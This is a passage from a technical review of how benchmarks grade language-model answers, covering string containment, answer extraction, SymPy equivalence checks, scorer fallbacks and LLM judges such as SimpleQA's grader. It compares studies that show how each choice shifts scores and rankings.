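| System | Mean length (tokens) | Human label | String match | Verdicts that agree with the human label | Correct answers accepted |
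|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR + FiD (exact match) | 4.8 | 68.9% | 59.2% | 89.7% | 85.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 31.4 | 65.5% | 50.7% | 84.8% | 77.1% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 41.9 | 73.0% | 57.9% | 80.3% | 76.2% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 39.9 | 78.8% | 61.8% | 82.5% | 78.1% |
| Bing Chat | 49.7 | 79.9% | 65.4% | 82.3% | 79.8% |

Containment scored 80% to 85% of the four models' answers correctly, while two people agreed on 95% to 97% of them. Most of containment's errors were false negatives. Across all five systems, including the exact-match system, 14.7% of responses were correct answers that string matching rejected, and 1.1% were wrong answers that it accepted. Its sensitivity was therefore about 0.80 and its specificity about 0.96.

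Wang and colleagues sorted a sample of 100 errors for each system. For the four models scored by containment, misleading mentions of the gold answer made up only 5% or 6% of the errors. Paraphrases were the largest group for three of them, at 60% for ChatGPT-4, 49% for Bing Chat and 37% for GPT-3.5. For ChatGPT-3.5, synonyms were the largest group, also at 37%.

The link with answer length is weaker here than the mechanism implies. Bing Chat wrote the longest answers of the four, and containment recognised a larger share of its correct answers than of the others', but only by a few percentage points. False positives were most common for ChatGPT-3.5, where 4.0% of accepted answers were wrong, compared with 0.3% for ChatGPT-4, which wrote answers of almost the same length. All these responses were short by present standards, so they are weak evidence about models that write pages of reasoning.

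Containment did better on TriviaQA, where it scored 90% to 92% of answers correctly and accepted about 90% of correct answers. One likely reason is that TriviaQA stores a list of aliases with each question, so the gold answers cover more of the possible wordings. In Badshah and Sajjad's study of newer models, however, the rule accepted only about 57% of correct answers. The false-negative rate evidently depends heavily on the questions and on how the models phrase their answers, so the rate on one benchmark is a poor guide to the rate on another.

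The accuracy of containment matching can also depend on the language. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, asked models for capitals, countries and official languages in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. They marked a response correct if it contained the gold answer after lowercasing. They then checked 750 responses by hand, 150 per language, and found that the rule was right in more than 95% of the English cases and more than 88% of the others.

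These figures are higher than EVOUNA's on Natural Questions, probably because the questions have short, definite answers and the prompt asked only for the answer. The gap between languages may come partly from spelling. Datta and colleagues produced the non-English gold answers by machine translation, and most of the faults they found in a sample were typing errors or variant spellings of names. A model gets no credit if it spells a town's name in Hindi differently from the translation.

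Models also scored much lower in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu than in English. If the extra grading errors were mostly false negatives, they made that drop look somewhat larger than it was. A difference of around seven points in the rule's reliability could explain a small drop but not a large one.

### What happens to comparisons

Containment matching can change how systems rank, because it may miss a larger share of one system's correct answers than another's, depending on how each system phrases them. Suppose two methods each answer 90% of questions correctly, but the rule recognises 80% of one method's correct answers and 90% of the other's. Ignoring false positives, they score 72% and 81%, so one appears nine points better even though they are equally accurate.

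In Wang and colleagues' data, string matching and human judgment ranked the systems in a fairly similar order, although the paper describes the rankings as diverging significantly. On Natural Questions, only one pair changed places. ChatGPT-3.5 beat DPR + FiD by 4.1 points according to the annotators but trailed it by 1.3 points under string matching. The mixed scoring can't explain this reversal, because exact match is stricter than containment, and scoring DPR + FiD by containment as well would have left its string-match lead the same or widened it. On TriviaQA, all five systems ranked in the same order under both methods.

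One weakness is that different annotators labelled different systems. One person judged DPR + FiD, GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-3.5, and two others judged ChatGPT-4 and Bing Chat. The two systems that swapped places had the same annotator, so differences between annotators can't explain the swap. Those differences could matter for the top two systems, whose human-judged scores on Natural Questions were only 1.1 points apart.

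#### Removing the reverse match

Fan and colleagues tested how far their own result depended on two-way matching. Their method, CorVer, rewards a model during training for sentences whose subject and object often appear near each other in Wikipedia. They compared it with FSPO, a rival training method, and with the untrained model, Llama 3.2 3B. They then rescored the answers to 35,821 questions from three benchmarks without the reverse match, so that an answer passed only if it contained a gold answer:

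| | Passed only by the reverse match | Two-way | One-way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 457 answers | 37.68% | 36.20% |
| FSPO | 432 answers | 40.60% | 39.36% |
| CorVer | 132 answers | 45.98% | 45.67% |

Without the reverse match, CorVer's lead over FSPO grew from 5.38 to 6.31 points. The reverse match had been helping CorVer's competitors, which more often answered with only part of the gold string. Some of those partial answers were presumably adequate, like "Hopper", and others useless, like "Edward", so the wider lead isn't necessarily more accurate.

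The three also ranked in the same order when a judge graded 300 of the questions. CorVer scored 54.3%, FSPO 47.3% and the untrained model 44.0%, compared with 52.3%, 47.0% and 42.0% by two-way matching on the same sample. The choice of scorer changed the gaps between them by less than two points.

#### When only the order is stable

Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues (2024) also used both kinds of scoring in *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation*. They compared two ways of giving a model new information. Retrieval fetches relevant documents and adds them to the prompt for each question. Prompt distillation trains the model to reproduce, without the documents, the answers it would give with them.

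Llama 3 8B's judge scores, averaged over four sets of documents, are 88.4% with distillation, 89.2% with retrieval and 90.0% with both. Conventional fine-tuning on the same training questions averages 80.7%. Kujanpää and colleagues graded the answers again by one-way containment and found the same relative trends, although the absolute scores differed.

That agreement supports the claim that distillation beats conventional fine-tuning, where the judge's gap was almost eight points. It gives less support to the claim that distillation nearly matches retrieval, which depends on the size of a 0.8-point gap. Two scorers can agree on which method is ahead but disagree on by how much, and a small difference in how the two methods phrase their answers could easily make such a gap several times larger or reverse it.

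### Fixing the rule in advance

Since the variants give different scores, a researcher who picks one after seeing the results can pick whichever favours their preferred method. Tran guarded against this by preregistering the scorer, the questions and the criterion for success before generating any answers. The main scorer was two-way containment. In the second of two preregistered replications, Tran also had a judge grade every answer and set a minimum accuracy for the judge. The judge fell short, so Tran kept containment as the main measure and reported the other scores beside it.

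This choice was reasonable because containment's faults were known and could be checked for in the responses, as Tran did with Mistral, whereas the judge had just failed its validation test. But preregistration only stops a researcher from picking a scorer for the results it gives. It didn't make containment accurate, and the preregistered rule produced the inflated 71% for Mistral.

The scoring method also changed the result of one of the study's formal tests. Tran had predicted that follow-up messages that didn't supply an answer would correct fewer than 15% of persistent errors. Under containment matching, every such message stayed below that limit. For Llama 3 8B, the message that came closest corrected 15 of 160 errors, or 9.4%. When Tran instead used the judge's verdicts and had a model settle disagreements between the judge and the matcher, the count rose to 24 of 160, exactly 15%,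 so the prediction failed for Llama.

In nine of those 24 apparent corrections, the model had already been right both times before the follow-up message, according to the new labels. These questions were in the sample of persistent errors because containment had wrongly rejected the earlier answers. After Tran selected the sample again using the new labels, the rate was 15 of 149, or 10.1%, back below the limit. When a study uses its scorer to choose which questions to examine, rescoring only the final answers mixes two definitions of "wrong", so the study has to select the sample again too.

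## Extracting the final answer and testing mathematical equivalence

Mathematics benchmarks usually extract one final answer and compare only that with the gold answer, because containment matching can accept a number from the model's working.

### Finding the final answer

A required-phrase rule takes the text after a phrase specified in the prompt, such as "Answer:". A boxed-answer rule takes the contents of `\boxed{}`, a command that frames an answer in LaTeX, the typesetting language that models often use for mathematics. A pattern rule takes the first or last piece of text that resembles an answer, such as a number or an option letter.

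Suppose the problem is to solve 4x = 2, the gold answer is "1/2", and a model writes: "Trying x = 3 gives 12, which is too large. Dividing by 4 gives `\boxed{0.5}`. Check: 4 × 0.5 = 2."

| Extraction rule | Extracted text | Compared as strings | Compared by value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text after "Answer:" | nothing | incorrect | incorrect |
| Boxed answer | 0.5 | incorrect | correct |
| First number | 3 | incorrect | incorrect |
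| Last number | 2 | incorrect | incorrect |

The model solved the equation, but only one of the eight combinations gives it credit. Keeping the last number works when a response ends with its answer, but here the model added a check after its answer.

A response can also contain several boxes. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test set for programs and models that grade answers, defines extraction as taking the contents of the last box. Its annotators follow the same convention, rejecting a response that derives the right result but then states a different final answer.

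### Comparing by value

Normalization for mathematics might delete dollar signs or replace one LaTeX fraction command with another. But a number or formula can take far more forms than any list of rules covers.

A symbolic equivalence check parses both answers into mathematical expressions, subtracts one from the other, and uses a computer algebra system, usually the Python library SymPy, to test whether the difference simplifies to zero. It accepts 0.5 for 1/2, 2√2 for √8, and x² − 2x + 1 for (x − 1)², all of which string comparison rejects.

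An answer can equal the gold answer and still be wrong if the problem asks for a specific form. If the problem is to factor x² − 2x + 1, a response that repeats the expression is equal to the gold answer, (x − 1)², but isn't factored. Answering "√8" is likewise wrong when the task is to simplify √8.

Simplification can also fail to show that two equal expressions are equal, and no program can decide equality for every pair of expressions. *ERBench* (2026), a benchmark for programs that recover equations from data, compares two checks for equivalence. The symbolic check tests whether the difference or ratio of two functions simplifies to a constant. The numerical check computes the difference and ratio at 1,000 random points and tests whether either stays almost constant. According to *ERBench*, the symbolic check can only err by rejecting equivalent functions, and the numerical check can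 only err by accepting different ones, so the true rate lies between the rates they report. On test pairs built from a set of physics equations, both checks were right every time.

That guarantee covers the algebra, but the scorer must first parse the answer correctly. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested this step by rewriting 4,990 gold answers in ways that preserve their meaning. Any rejection of a rewritten answer was therefore a false negative, so nobody had to label the answers by hand. The four checkers tested accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent answers.

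The two lowest figures, 53.8% and 79.9%, came from two configurations of the same library, Hugging Face's Math-Verify. The two configurations gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the pairs. In the default configuration, spaces, line breaks and punctuation, rather than hard algebra, caused 93.0% of the failures. For example, it accepted a fraction but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop.

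As Xin acknowledges, these percentages don't show how many points a model would lose on a benchmark, because models produce some rewritings more often than others. A full stop, for instance, usually falls outside the boxed answer, so boxed extraction would normally remove it.

One of the four checkers also accepted wrong answers. It compares strings, then numbers, then symbolic expressions, and its numerical step allows a relative error of 10⁻⁴. An off-by-one answer has a relative error of 1/g, where g is the gold answer, so it passes once g reaches 10,000. On a counting problem with the answer 10,000, for example, the checker would mark 10,001 correct. Xin found that, of the off-by-one answers it judged, the checker rejected all those with gold answers below 10,000 and accepted all the others.

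Such false positives seem to be uncommon on ordinary mathematics problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on these programs, reports that at least 99% of the mathematics answers that rule-based checkers accept are correct. On average, the checkers accept 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35% to 58% on general science questions, where answers mix symbols, units and words. As with exact match, most errors are false negatives.

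### Re-scoring a leaderboard

The largest public demonstration came from the leaderboard that had removed DROP. Its mathematics section, MATH-Hard, used 1,324 of the hardest competition problems in the MATH dataset. Each prompt included five worked examples, and models had to end their responses with the same wording as the examples: "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." The scorer extracted the answer from that wording and compared it with the gold answer using SymPy.

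Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes how the leaderboard's old scorer failed at extracting, parsing and comparing answers. It extracted nothing from "Concluding he has `\boxed{5}` cars". It couldn't parse "100%" or a matrix, and it parsed the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 as 0. Even when parsing succeeded, it treated "k = 1" as different from "1", and 1/3 as different from 0.333333.

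In February 2025, Hugging Face re-scored all 3,751 models ever submitted, using Math-Verify. On average, models got credit for 61 more problems, which raised their scores by 4.66 points. The gains were larger in algebra (8.27 points) and prealgebra (6.93 points), which Hugging Face attributes to answers in the form of sets and matrices. Some models gained nearly 90 points on those subjects.

The change varied widely around the average from one model family to another. DeepSeek models' scores almost tripled because the models usually put their answers in boxes, which the old scorer couldn't read. Scores for Alibaba's Qwen models more than doubled. Nvidia's AceMath models took the top places in the mathematics ranking. On the overall leaderboard, which combined mathematics with other tasks, the top four stayed the same, but some models rose 200 places or more.

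These gains count answers that the new scorer accepts, and Hugging Face gives no human-labelled estimate of how many of those answers were wrong. But most of the examples are plainly correct answers that the old code failed to read, so a large part of the increase is almost certainly real. The claim that Math-Verify had "completely fixed" these problems was too strong. In Xin's later audit, Math-Verify's default configuration still rejected 37.5% of equivalent rewritings of sets and intervals.

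### Three scores for the same answers

*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation*, a post from May 2026, separates extraction from comparison more clearly. It tested Qwen3 models on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, with eight responses per problem. The prompt asked the model to finish with a line beginning "Answer:", but Qwen3 had learned in earlier training to box its answers, and it often gave only the box.

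The authors scored the same 4,000 responses from each model in three ways:

- Scorer A looks for "Answer:" in the last 300 characters and compares normalized strings.
- Scorer B does the same, but uses the boxed answer if it finds no such line.
- Scorer C runs Math-Verify on the full response, with its own extraction and a symbolic comparison.

Qwen3-8B scored 18.55% under A, 78.15% under B and 96.35% under C. Reading the box added 59.60 points between A and B. That is about six times the largest effect of extraction on MATH scores that *Checking the Checkers* reports, which is 10 points.

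The post attributes the remaining 18.20 points to symbolic equivalence, but moving from B to C also changes the extraction code, which could account for some of the gain. Results on AIME, a competition whose answers are whole numbers, offer a rough check. Equivalent forms should matter little there, and switching from B to C added only 1.25 to 3.33 points. Extraction may therefore explain a few of the 18 points on MATH-500, but probably not most of them.

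#### When training changes the format

The researchers had been developing CRISP, which trains a model to reason more briefly by teaching it to answer an ordinary prompt as it would if the prompt had asked it to be concise. CRISP cut a typical Qwen3-8B response on MATH-500 from about 4,900 tokens to 2,050. The post calls the models "base" before this training, although Qwen had already trained them to reason.

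| Model | Scorer | Before CRISP | After CRISP | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | A | 18.55% | 84.97% | +66.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | B | 78.15% | 85.70% | +7.55 |
| Qwen3-8B | C | 96.35% | 93.00% | −3.35 |
| Qwen3-14B | A | 35.05% | 84.17% | +49.12 |
| Qwen3-14B | B | 71.73% | 84.55% | +12.82 |
| Qwen3-14B | C | 94.53% | 91.00% | −3.53 |

CRISP appears to raise Qwen3-8B's score by 66 points under scorer A and lower it by 3 under scorer C. The trained model more often wrote the requested "Answer:" line and used simpler notation, such as "1/2" instead of a LaTeX fraction. Both changes raise the score under A. The 66-point gain reflects better adherence to the prompt's format, but it is little evidence of better mathematical ability.

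The 3-point loss is misleading too. After training, the model often left out the box, and Math-Verify's default extraction could read an unboxed "Answer:" line only if it contained a number or simple arithmetic. It missed names, option letters and some fractions and sets. To fix this, an added second pass puts the text after "Answer:" in a box and runs Math-Verify again. A response is accepted if either pass succeeds.

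The extra pass recovered 129 of the trained 8B model's responses, raising its score to about 96.2%. It added at most 0.73 points to any model before training, so the untrained 8B model would score between 96.35% and 97.08%, and the loss after training shrinks to less than one point. For the 14B model, the same calculation turns a loss of 3.5 points into a gain of between one and two. A fair comparison requires the same scorer for both versions of a model, but it can still be unfair if that scorer parses one version's format better than the other's.

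### What happens when extraction fails

The scorers above mark a response incorrect when they find no answer. Some benchmarks use a different fallback, such as guessing at random or choosing the option that most resembles the response.

In *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, Hasan and Lwowski (2026) audited the scoring code of eight multiple-choice benchmarks for models that accept both images and text. They ran five open models, each small enough for a single consumer graphics card, scored the stored responses with each benchmark's own code, and then changed only the fallback.

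The MMAD benchmark tests whether models can spot faults in industrial products. If its main method fails to extract an answer, the scorer picks the option spelled most like the response, however weak the resemblance. When a model was asked whether a part was defective, it replied "The object is a nail". The scorer matched this to "Yes", which happened to be the gold answer, so the model got credit without answering the question.

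With this fallback, Pixtral 12B scored 65.6% and Llama 3.2 11B scored 74.1% on MMAD's 1,670 questions. Marking unreadable responses incorrect lowered their scores by 21 to 22 points, to 44.4% and 52.2%. The other three models always gave a clean option letter, so their scores didn't change.

People read 110 of the responses from which the scorer couldn't extract a letter. The models had committed to an option in only 23% of them, but the closest-option rule marked 72% correct. Marking them all incorrect would also misgrade the 17% that stated the right answer in words, for example by writing "No" instead of the option's letter.

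How much a fallback adds to a score depends on how often the scorer uses it and how often its guesses are right. A random guess among k options is right 1/k of the time on average, so if extraction fails on 20% of responses to four-option questions, guessing adds about 5 points. On MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions whose scorer guesses at random when extraction fails, the fallback added between 0.7 and 8.7 points.

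MathVision shows that frequent extraction failures don't by themselves inflate a score. Its scorer failed to extract an answer from 54% to 69% of responses, the highest rates in the audit for most of the models. It marked those responses incorrect, so the fallback added nothing to the scores. The scores could still be too low, because some of those responses may have been correct. MathVista uses a language model to extract the answer before applying a closest-option rule. With this step, the rule's effect fell from about 10 points to 0.9.

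The closest-option rule can also lower a score. PMC-VQA, a medical benchmark, applies it to every response, even those with a readable answer letter. This replaced enough of Llama's correct answers to lower its score by 21 points.

#### A pair of parentheses

The largest effect in the audit came from answer extraction. The scorer for ScienceQA, a benchmark of school science questions, accepts only the wording "The answer is X." with a bare letter, but the models usually wrote "The answer is (X)." Of the 507 Llama responses that the scorer couldn't parse, 460 contained the version with parentheses. The scorer replaced these answers with random choices.

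Hasan and Lwowski changed the regular expression in ScienceQA's code to accept both forms, which differ only in punctuation, and marked the remaining failures incorrect. Llama's score rose 29.5 points, from 44.8% to 74.3%. The size of the effect depends on the prompt, since a prompt that showed the exact format would probably have produced fewer mismatches.

Changing only the fallback didn't reliably reorder the models. The top model changed only on MMMU, and that change was small enough to be due to chance. But changing the extraction rule moved Llama from last to fourth on ScienceQA. With only five models, the audit can't rule out reorderings on a larger leaderboard, where scores are often closer together.

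### Why reasoning models make extraction harder

A model that always answers in the requested format can still receive the wrong score if the scorer extracts an option from the model's working instead of its final answer.

MMAD's repository contains thirteen scoring scripts for different models. Eleven keep the last option letter they find and two keep the first. Hasan and Lwowski tried both rules on Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which scored 78.4% with the last match and 68.9% with the first. The model tended to list the options before choosing one, so the first letter often came from that list. Extraction never failed and the scorer never used its fallback, so neither explains the 9.5-point difference.

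Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, compared several extraction rules on five open reasoning models. Three were Qwen3 models of different sizes, and two were smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The table shows three of the five on GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems:

| Extraction rule | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B | R1-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
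| Strict phrase | 3.3% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| Flexible pattern | 33.3% | 19.3% | 85.1% |
| Format requested in the prompt | 93.5% | 88.6% | 85.8% |
| Many variants of "the answer is" | 89.6% | 91.9% | 83.4% |

R1-Qwen3-8B leads Qwen3-32B by almost 52 points under the flexible pattern, but Qwen3-32B leads by almost 8 when the prompt requests a particular format and the scorer looks for it. Because the prompt also changed, extraction may not explain the whole reversal, but no plausible difference in arithmetic ability would produce one this large.

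The models' ranking also changed on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam. When the extraction rule required a strict phrase, the smallest Qwen3 model came first and the middle-sized one last, but accepting many variants of the phrase swapped their positions. On the questions that ask which statement is not correct, a rule that searches for "the correct answer is" can pick up an option that the model discussed and ruled out.

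Some responses contain no final answer. Jo and colleagues limited generation to 4,096 tokens, which cut off between 2.8% and 6.8% of the MMLU responses before the reasoning was complete. A rule that takes the last capital letter will often extract one from these responses, whether or not the model had settled on it.

#### Asking the model again

Jo and colleagues propose Answer Regeneration, in which the evaluator gives the model its original prompt and response, adds "Answer:" and asks it to continue without further reasoning. The new output is short and easy to score. On multiple-choice questions, the evaluator can use option probabilities instead.

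On MMLU, regeneration scored between 1.2 and 5.0 points higher than each model's best extraction rule. A higher score alone isn't evidence of better extraction, so Jo and colleagues also labelled 300 responses on which the two methods disagreed. Regeneration matched the human labels much more often. It also ranked the three Qwen3 models by size, which Jo and colleagues take as a further sign of accuracy, but this is weaker evidence because a larger model can do worse on a particular benchmark.

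Regeneration also changes what the benchmark measures. If a response stopped before reaching an answer, the extra step gives the model another chance to produce one. If a different model performs that step, it may also add its own knowledge. R1-Llama-8B scored 68.8% on MMLU when it finished its own responses and 72.5% when Qwen3-8B finished them. Jo and colleagues therefore recommend using the evaluated model for both steps, although some regenerated answers still contradict explicit statements in the original response.

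### Replacing symbolic checks with a judge

Yosef, Anschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Math Reasoning Evaluation*, argue for replacing symbolic comparison with a language-model judge. In their view, fixed rules can't cover all the ways models write mathematics, while a judge can recognise that two answers mean the same thing. They present failures of symbolic scoring in two widely used frameworks, Lighteval and SimpleRL, and report clear improvements with their own judge.

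The argument is strongest for complicated answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark whose answers are equations, sets, matrices and similar objects. In one example, symbolic checking failed to match −4ni with −4in because the letters were in a different order and one answer used another typeface for i. In another, it failed because two otherwise identical formulas used n and m for the counting variable. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) reports similar trouble with separate ranges and with questions that have several valid tuples.

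Aggarwal and colleagues also collected answers on which Math-Verify and a judge, OpenAI's o3, disagreed. They removed cases where two annotators gave different labels or were unsure, which left 168. The judge was right on 94.05% of them and Math-Verify on 5.95%.

These figures show that when the two scorers disagree on this kind of answer, Math-Verify is usually wrong. They don't measure either scorer's overall accuracy, because the sample leaves out every answer that both scorers got right or both got wrong. The percentages must add up to 100 because there are only two possible verdicts, so one scorer has to be right whenever they disagree.

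Aggarwal and colleagues deliberately sampled equal numbers of each kind of disagreement, and their precision and recall figures imply that Math-Verify wrongly accepted 88 answers and wrongly rejected 70. The high precision of rule-based checkers on simpler mathematics may therefore not carry over to complicated objects. Partial parsing is a likely cause of the wrong acceptances, since two different formulas can look equal if the program parses only the part they share.

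Judges also make mistakes on mathematics. Li and colleagues tested judges on about 1,000 expert-level problems. When the judges could read the full response and reason before giving a verdict, Qwen3-14B was the most accurate on mathematics, agreeing with the human labels on 85.4% of responses. The same model agreed with the labels on 93.45% of Aggarwal and colleagues' 168 cases, so a judge's accuracy on one set of answers may not hold on another.

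### Requiring answers that a program can check

A benchmark can avoid much of this difficulty by restricting the form of the answer. In *FrontierMath*, a collection of very hard math problems from the research group Epoch AI, every answer must be an exact integer or an object that SymPy can represent, such as a matrix or a formula (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024). A script then checks the answer against the known solution. Reviewers also check that problems are hard to guess, aiming for less than a 1% chance of success without doing the mathematics.

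Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes the current method, in which the model must submit a short Python function called `answer()`. The prompt specifies the type of object the function must return, and the function may run for up to 30 seconds. The scorer doesn't have to search the model's reasoning for an answer or interpret LaTeX, so most of the failures described above can't occur. A model that never submits a function gets no credit.

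*Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) uses a similar format but needs an extra check. Some of its problems ask for an exact formula, but a submitted Python function could return a numerical approximation instead. A language model therefore inspects the code for forbidden operations. Scoring still depends on a model's judgment, but only about whether the submission follows the rules.

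This approach limits which problems a benchmark can include. Evan Chen, a mathematics olympiad coach who blogs as vEnhance, points out that many olympiad problems have no short answer, and that the short answers that do exist are often easy to guess but hard to prove. Olympiads can use such problems because people grade the proofs. FrontierMath needs problems where finding the answer is the hard part.

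A strict format also does not prevent errors in the problems or their gold answers. In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues estimated from a second review that about 1 in 20 FrontierMath problems needed correction. In June 2026 Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems, correcting 135 and removing 12.

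## Judge-based grading against a reference answer

When a language model judges the responses, a benchmark's makers do not have to list every acceptable wording or restrict the form of the answer. The judge's instructions replace the rules for normalization, extraction and aliases, and small differences between instructions can change the verdict.

### The procedure

1. The program inserts the question, the gold answer and the response into a fixed prompt.
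2. The judge writes a verdict, sometimes after copying out the final answer and explaining its decision.
3. The program searches the judge's text for the verdict.
4. After the last item, the program turns the verdicts into a score.

*MedBrowseComp* (2025), a test of medical research on the web, uses a typical judge prompt. The judge has to fill in three fields: the final answer it found in the response (or "None"), an explanation based only on comparing that answer with the reference answer, and a verdict of "yes" or "no".

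Some evaluators give the judge an extracted answer instead of the full response, as in *Cortex* (2026). This simplifies the judge's task, but if extraction keeps the wrong part of the response, the judge can't recover the right one.

Evaluators also need a rule for cases where the judge gives no clear verdict. In *HyperBrowseComp*, a set of very hard web-search questions in 13 languages, Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues (2026) count a response as incorrect if the judge's text contains no clear "yes" or "no". They run most of their tests in Inspect, whose own policy is to exclude such items when calculating accuracy.

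The term "LLM-as-a-judge" also covers two other tasks. One is grading a response without a gold answer, where the judge has to determine who painted *Nighthawks*. The other is pairwise comparison, where the judge picks the better of two responses, which yields a win rate instead of an accuracy. A pairwise judge may have to choose between "Norman Rockwell" and "Grant Wood" even though both are wrong.

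### From verdicts to a score

With two verdicts, the score is simply the share of responses marked correct. A third verdict separates wrong answers from admissions of ignorance. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced the best-known example, OpenAI's SimpleQA, which has 4,326 short factual questions. Its judge chooses between these verdicts:

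- "Correct" means that the response fully contains the gold answer and doesn't contradict it.
- "Incorrect" means that the response contradicts the gold answer in any way, even with a hedge.
- "Not attempted" means that the response doesn't fully give the gold answer but doesn't contradict it either.

Let *c*, *i* and *n* be the numbers of correct, incorrect and not-attempted responses. SimpleQA reports the share of all questions answered correctly, *c*/(*c* + *i* + *n*), and the share of attempted questions answered correctly, *c*/(*c* + *i*). Its headline F-score is the harmonic mean of the two:

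F = 2*c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *n*)

This formula rewards some guessing. Wei and colleagues note that a guess with a better than even chance of being right always raises the expected F-score, but less likely guesses can raise it too. A guess adds 2 to the denominator and, if it is right, 2 to the numerator, while declining to answer adds 1 to the denominator. A guess therefore raises the expected F-score whenever its chance of being right exceeds about half the model's current F-score. For a model with an F-score of 40%, that threshold is about 20%.

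Wei and colleagues also describe a score without this loophole, which gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for no attempt and −*p* for a wrong answer. Someone has to choose *p*, and the choice matters. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions from Google, tested two models with almost identical F-scores:

| | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | F-score | Score with *p* = 1 |
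|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 28.3% | +2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8% | 69.1% | 3.1% | 28.2% | −41.3 |

Gemini leads on accuracy, the two models tie on F-score, and Claude is far ahead under the penalty. The F-score and the penalized score also depend on how well the judge distinguishes wrong answers from non-answers. If the judge moved 10 percentage points of Claude's responses from "not attempted" to "incorrect", Claude's F-score would fall to 26.4%, while its accuracy would stay the same.

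### What current benchmarks tell their judges

SimpleQA's original paper describes the judge only as a prompted ChatGPT model. The prompt lists graded examples, most of them about the names of Barack Obama's children, followed by rules for numbers, typing errors and missing details. Wei and colleagues didn't study the judge formally, but they read 300 graded responses, 100 for each verdict, and disagreed with only two of the grades.

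SimpleQA Verified uses the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 as its judge, with a longer prompt. To find weak spots in the old instructions, Haas and colleagues had the judge grade each response ten times with high randomness, then read the responses on which its verdicts varied most. They made three main changes.

The new prompt has the judge grade only the part that answers the question, so added details no longer count against a response unless they contradict the gold answer. It also changes how the judge treats a response that lists several candidates, as (d) does. Gold answers for numerical questions now include an acceptable range, which replaces a rule about significant figures.

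In one example, the gold answer for the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 was 2,111,578. The old judge rejected a response of 2,111,532, which is off by 46. The new acceptable range is 2,006,000 to 2,217,157, which is wide for a question that asks for "the exact number". Adding ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same 1,073 questions.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of 2,500 expert-written academic questions, uses OpenAI's o3-mini as its judge. The evaluated model gives its reasoning, a final answer and its confidence. The judge accepts equivalent forms of the reference answer, such as a decimal in place of a fraction. *MedBrowseComp* took most of its judging instructions from this benchmark but dropped the confidence estimate.

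BrowseComp is OpenAI's test of persistent web search. According to the documentation of EvalScope, an open-source evaluation program, it has 1,266 questions and requires an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score for each. Answers are graded correct or incorrect. *HyperBrowseComp*, which builds on it, uses the same answer format. Its judge extracts the exact answer and is instructed to consider "only meaningful differences" from the gold answer. Aji and colleagues have each model grade its own responses in a fresh conversation, rather than using the same judge for every model.

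Other researchers often keep a benchmark's grading prompt but change the judge. *SealQA* (2025) uses SimpleQA's grading instructions with GPT-4o mini as the judge. *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (2026) grades SimpleQA Verified with Qwen3-32B and adds a grading rule. Two scores on "SimpleQA" may therefore come from different judges following different rules.

### The Nighthawks responses under different instructions

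The table shows the grades that the responses to "Who painted Nighthawks?" receive under three sets of instructions. The gold answer is "Edward Hopper". The two-way column follows the prompt in *HyperBrowseComp*.

| | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified | Two-way prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) "edward hopper." | correct | correct | correct |
| (b) "The painter was Edward Hopper, in 1942." | correct | correct | correct |
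| (c) "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper." | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |
| (d) "Either Edward Hopper or Norman Rockwell." | incorrect | not attempted | incorrect |
| (e) "Hopper" | correct | correct | correct |
| (f) "Norman Rockwell" | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |
| Share correct | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| F-score | 50% | 55% | – |

All three agree with the human reader about which responses are correct, including (b), (c) and (e), which most of the string rules graded wrongly. Only the grade for (d) changes. SimpleQA's prompt includes a response very similar to (d), with three possible pairs of names for Obama's daughters, as an example of "incorrect". The SimpleQA Verified prompt lists almost the same response as "not attempted", because it never commits to one candidate. Haas and colleagues wanted to make sure that listing guesses is never rewarded. Both prompts do that, but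 grading (d) as "not attempted" instead of "incorrect" raises the F-score by about 5 points.

Shorter instructions leave more to the judge's discretion. *Cortex* defines "incorrect" to include contradictory answers and "not attempted" to include answers too vague to make a factual claim. A judge could reasonably put (d) under either label.

The verdict on response (e) is also less certain than the table suggests. The closest example in SimpleQA's prompt accepts "Michelle" for "Michelle Obama" because the question already mentions her husband's surname. The question about *Nighthawks* contains no part of Hopper's name, so the judge has to extend the rule to accept "Hopper". *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) adds a fourth verdict, "partial answer", for accurate responses at the wrong level of detail, and "Hopper" might well receive it.

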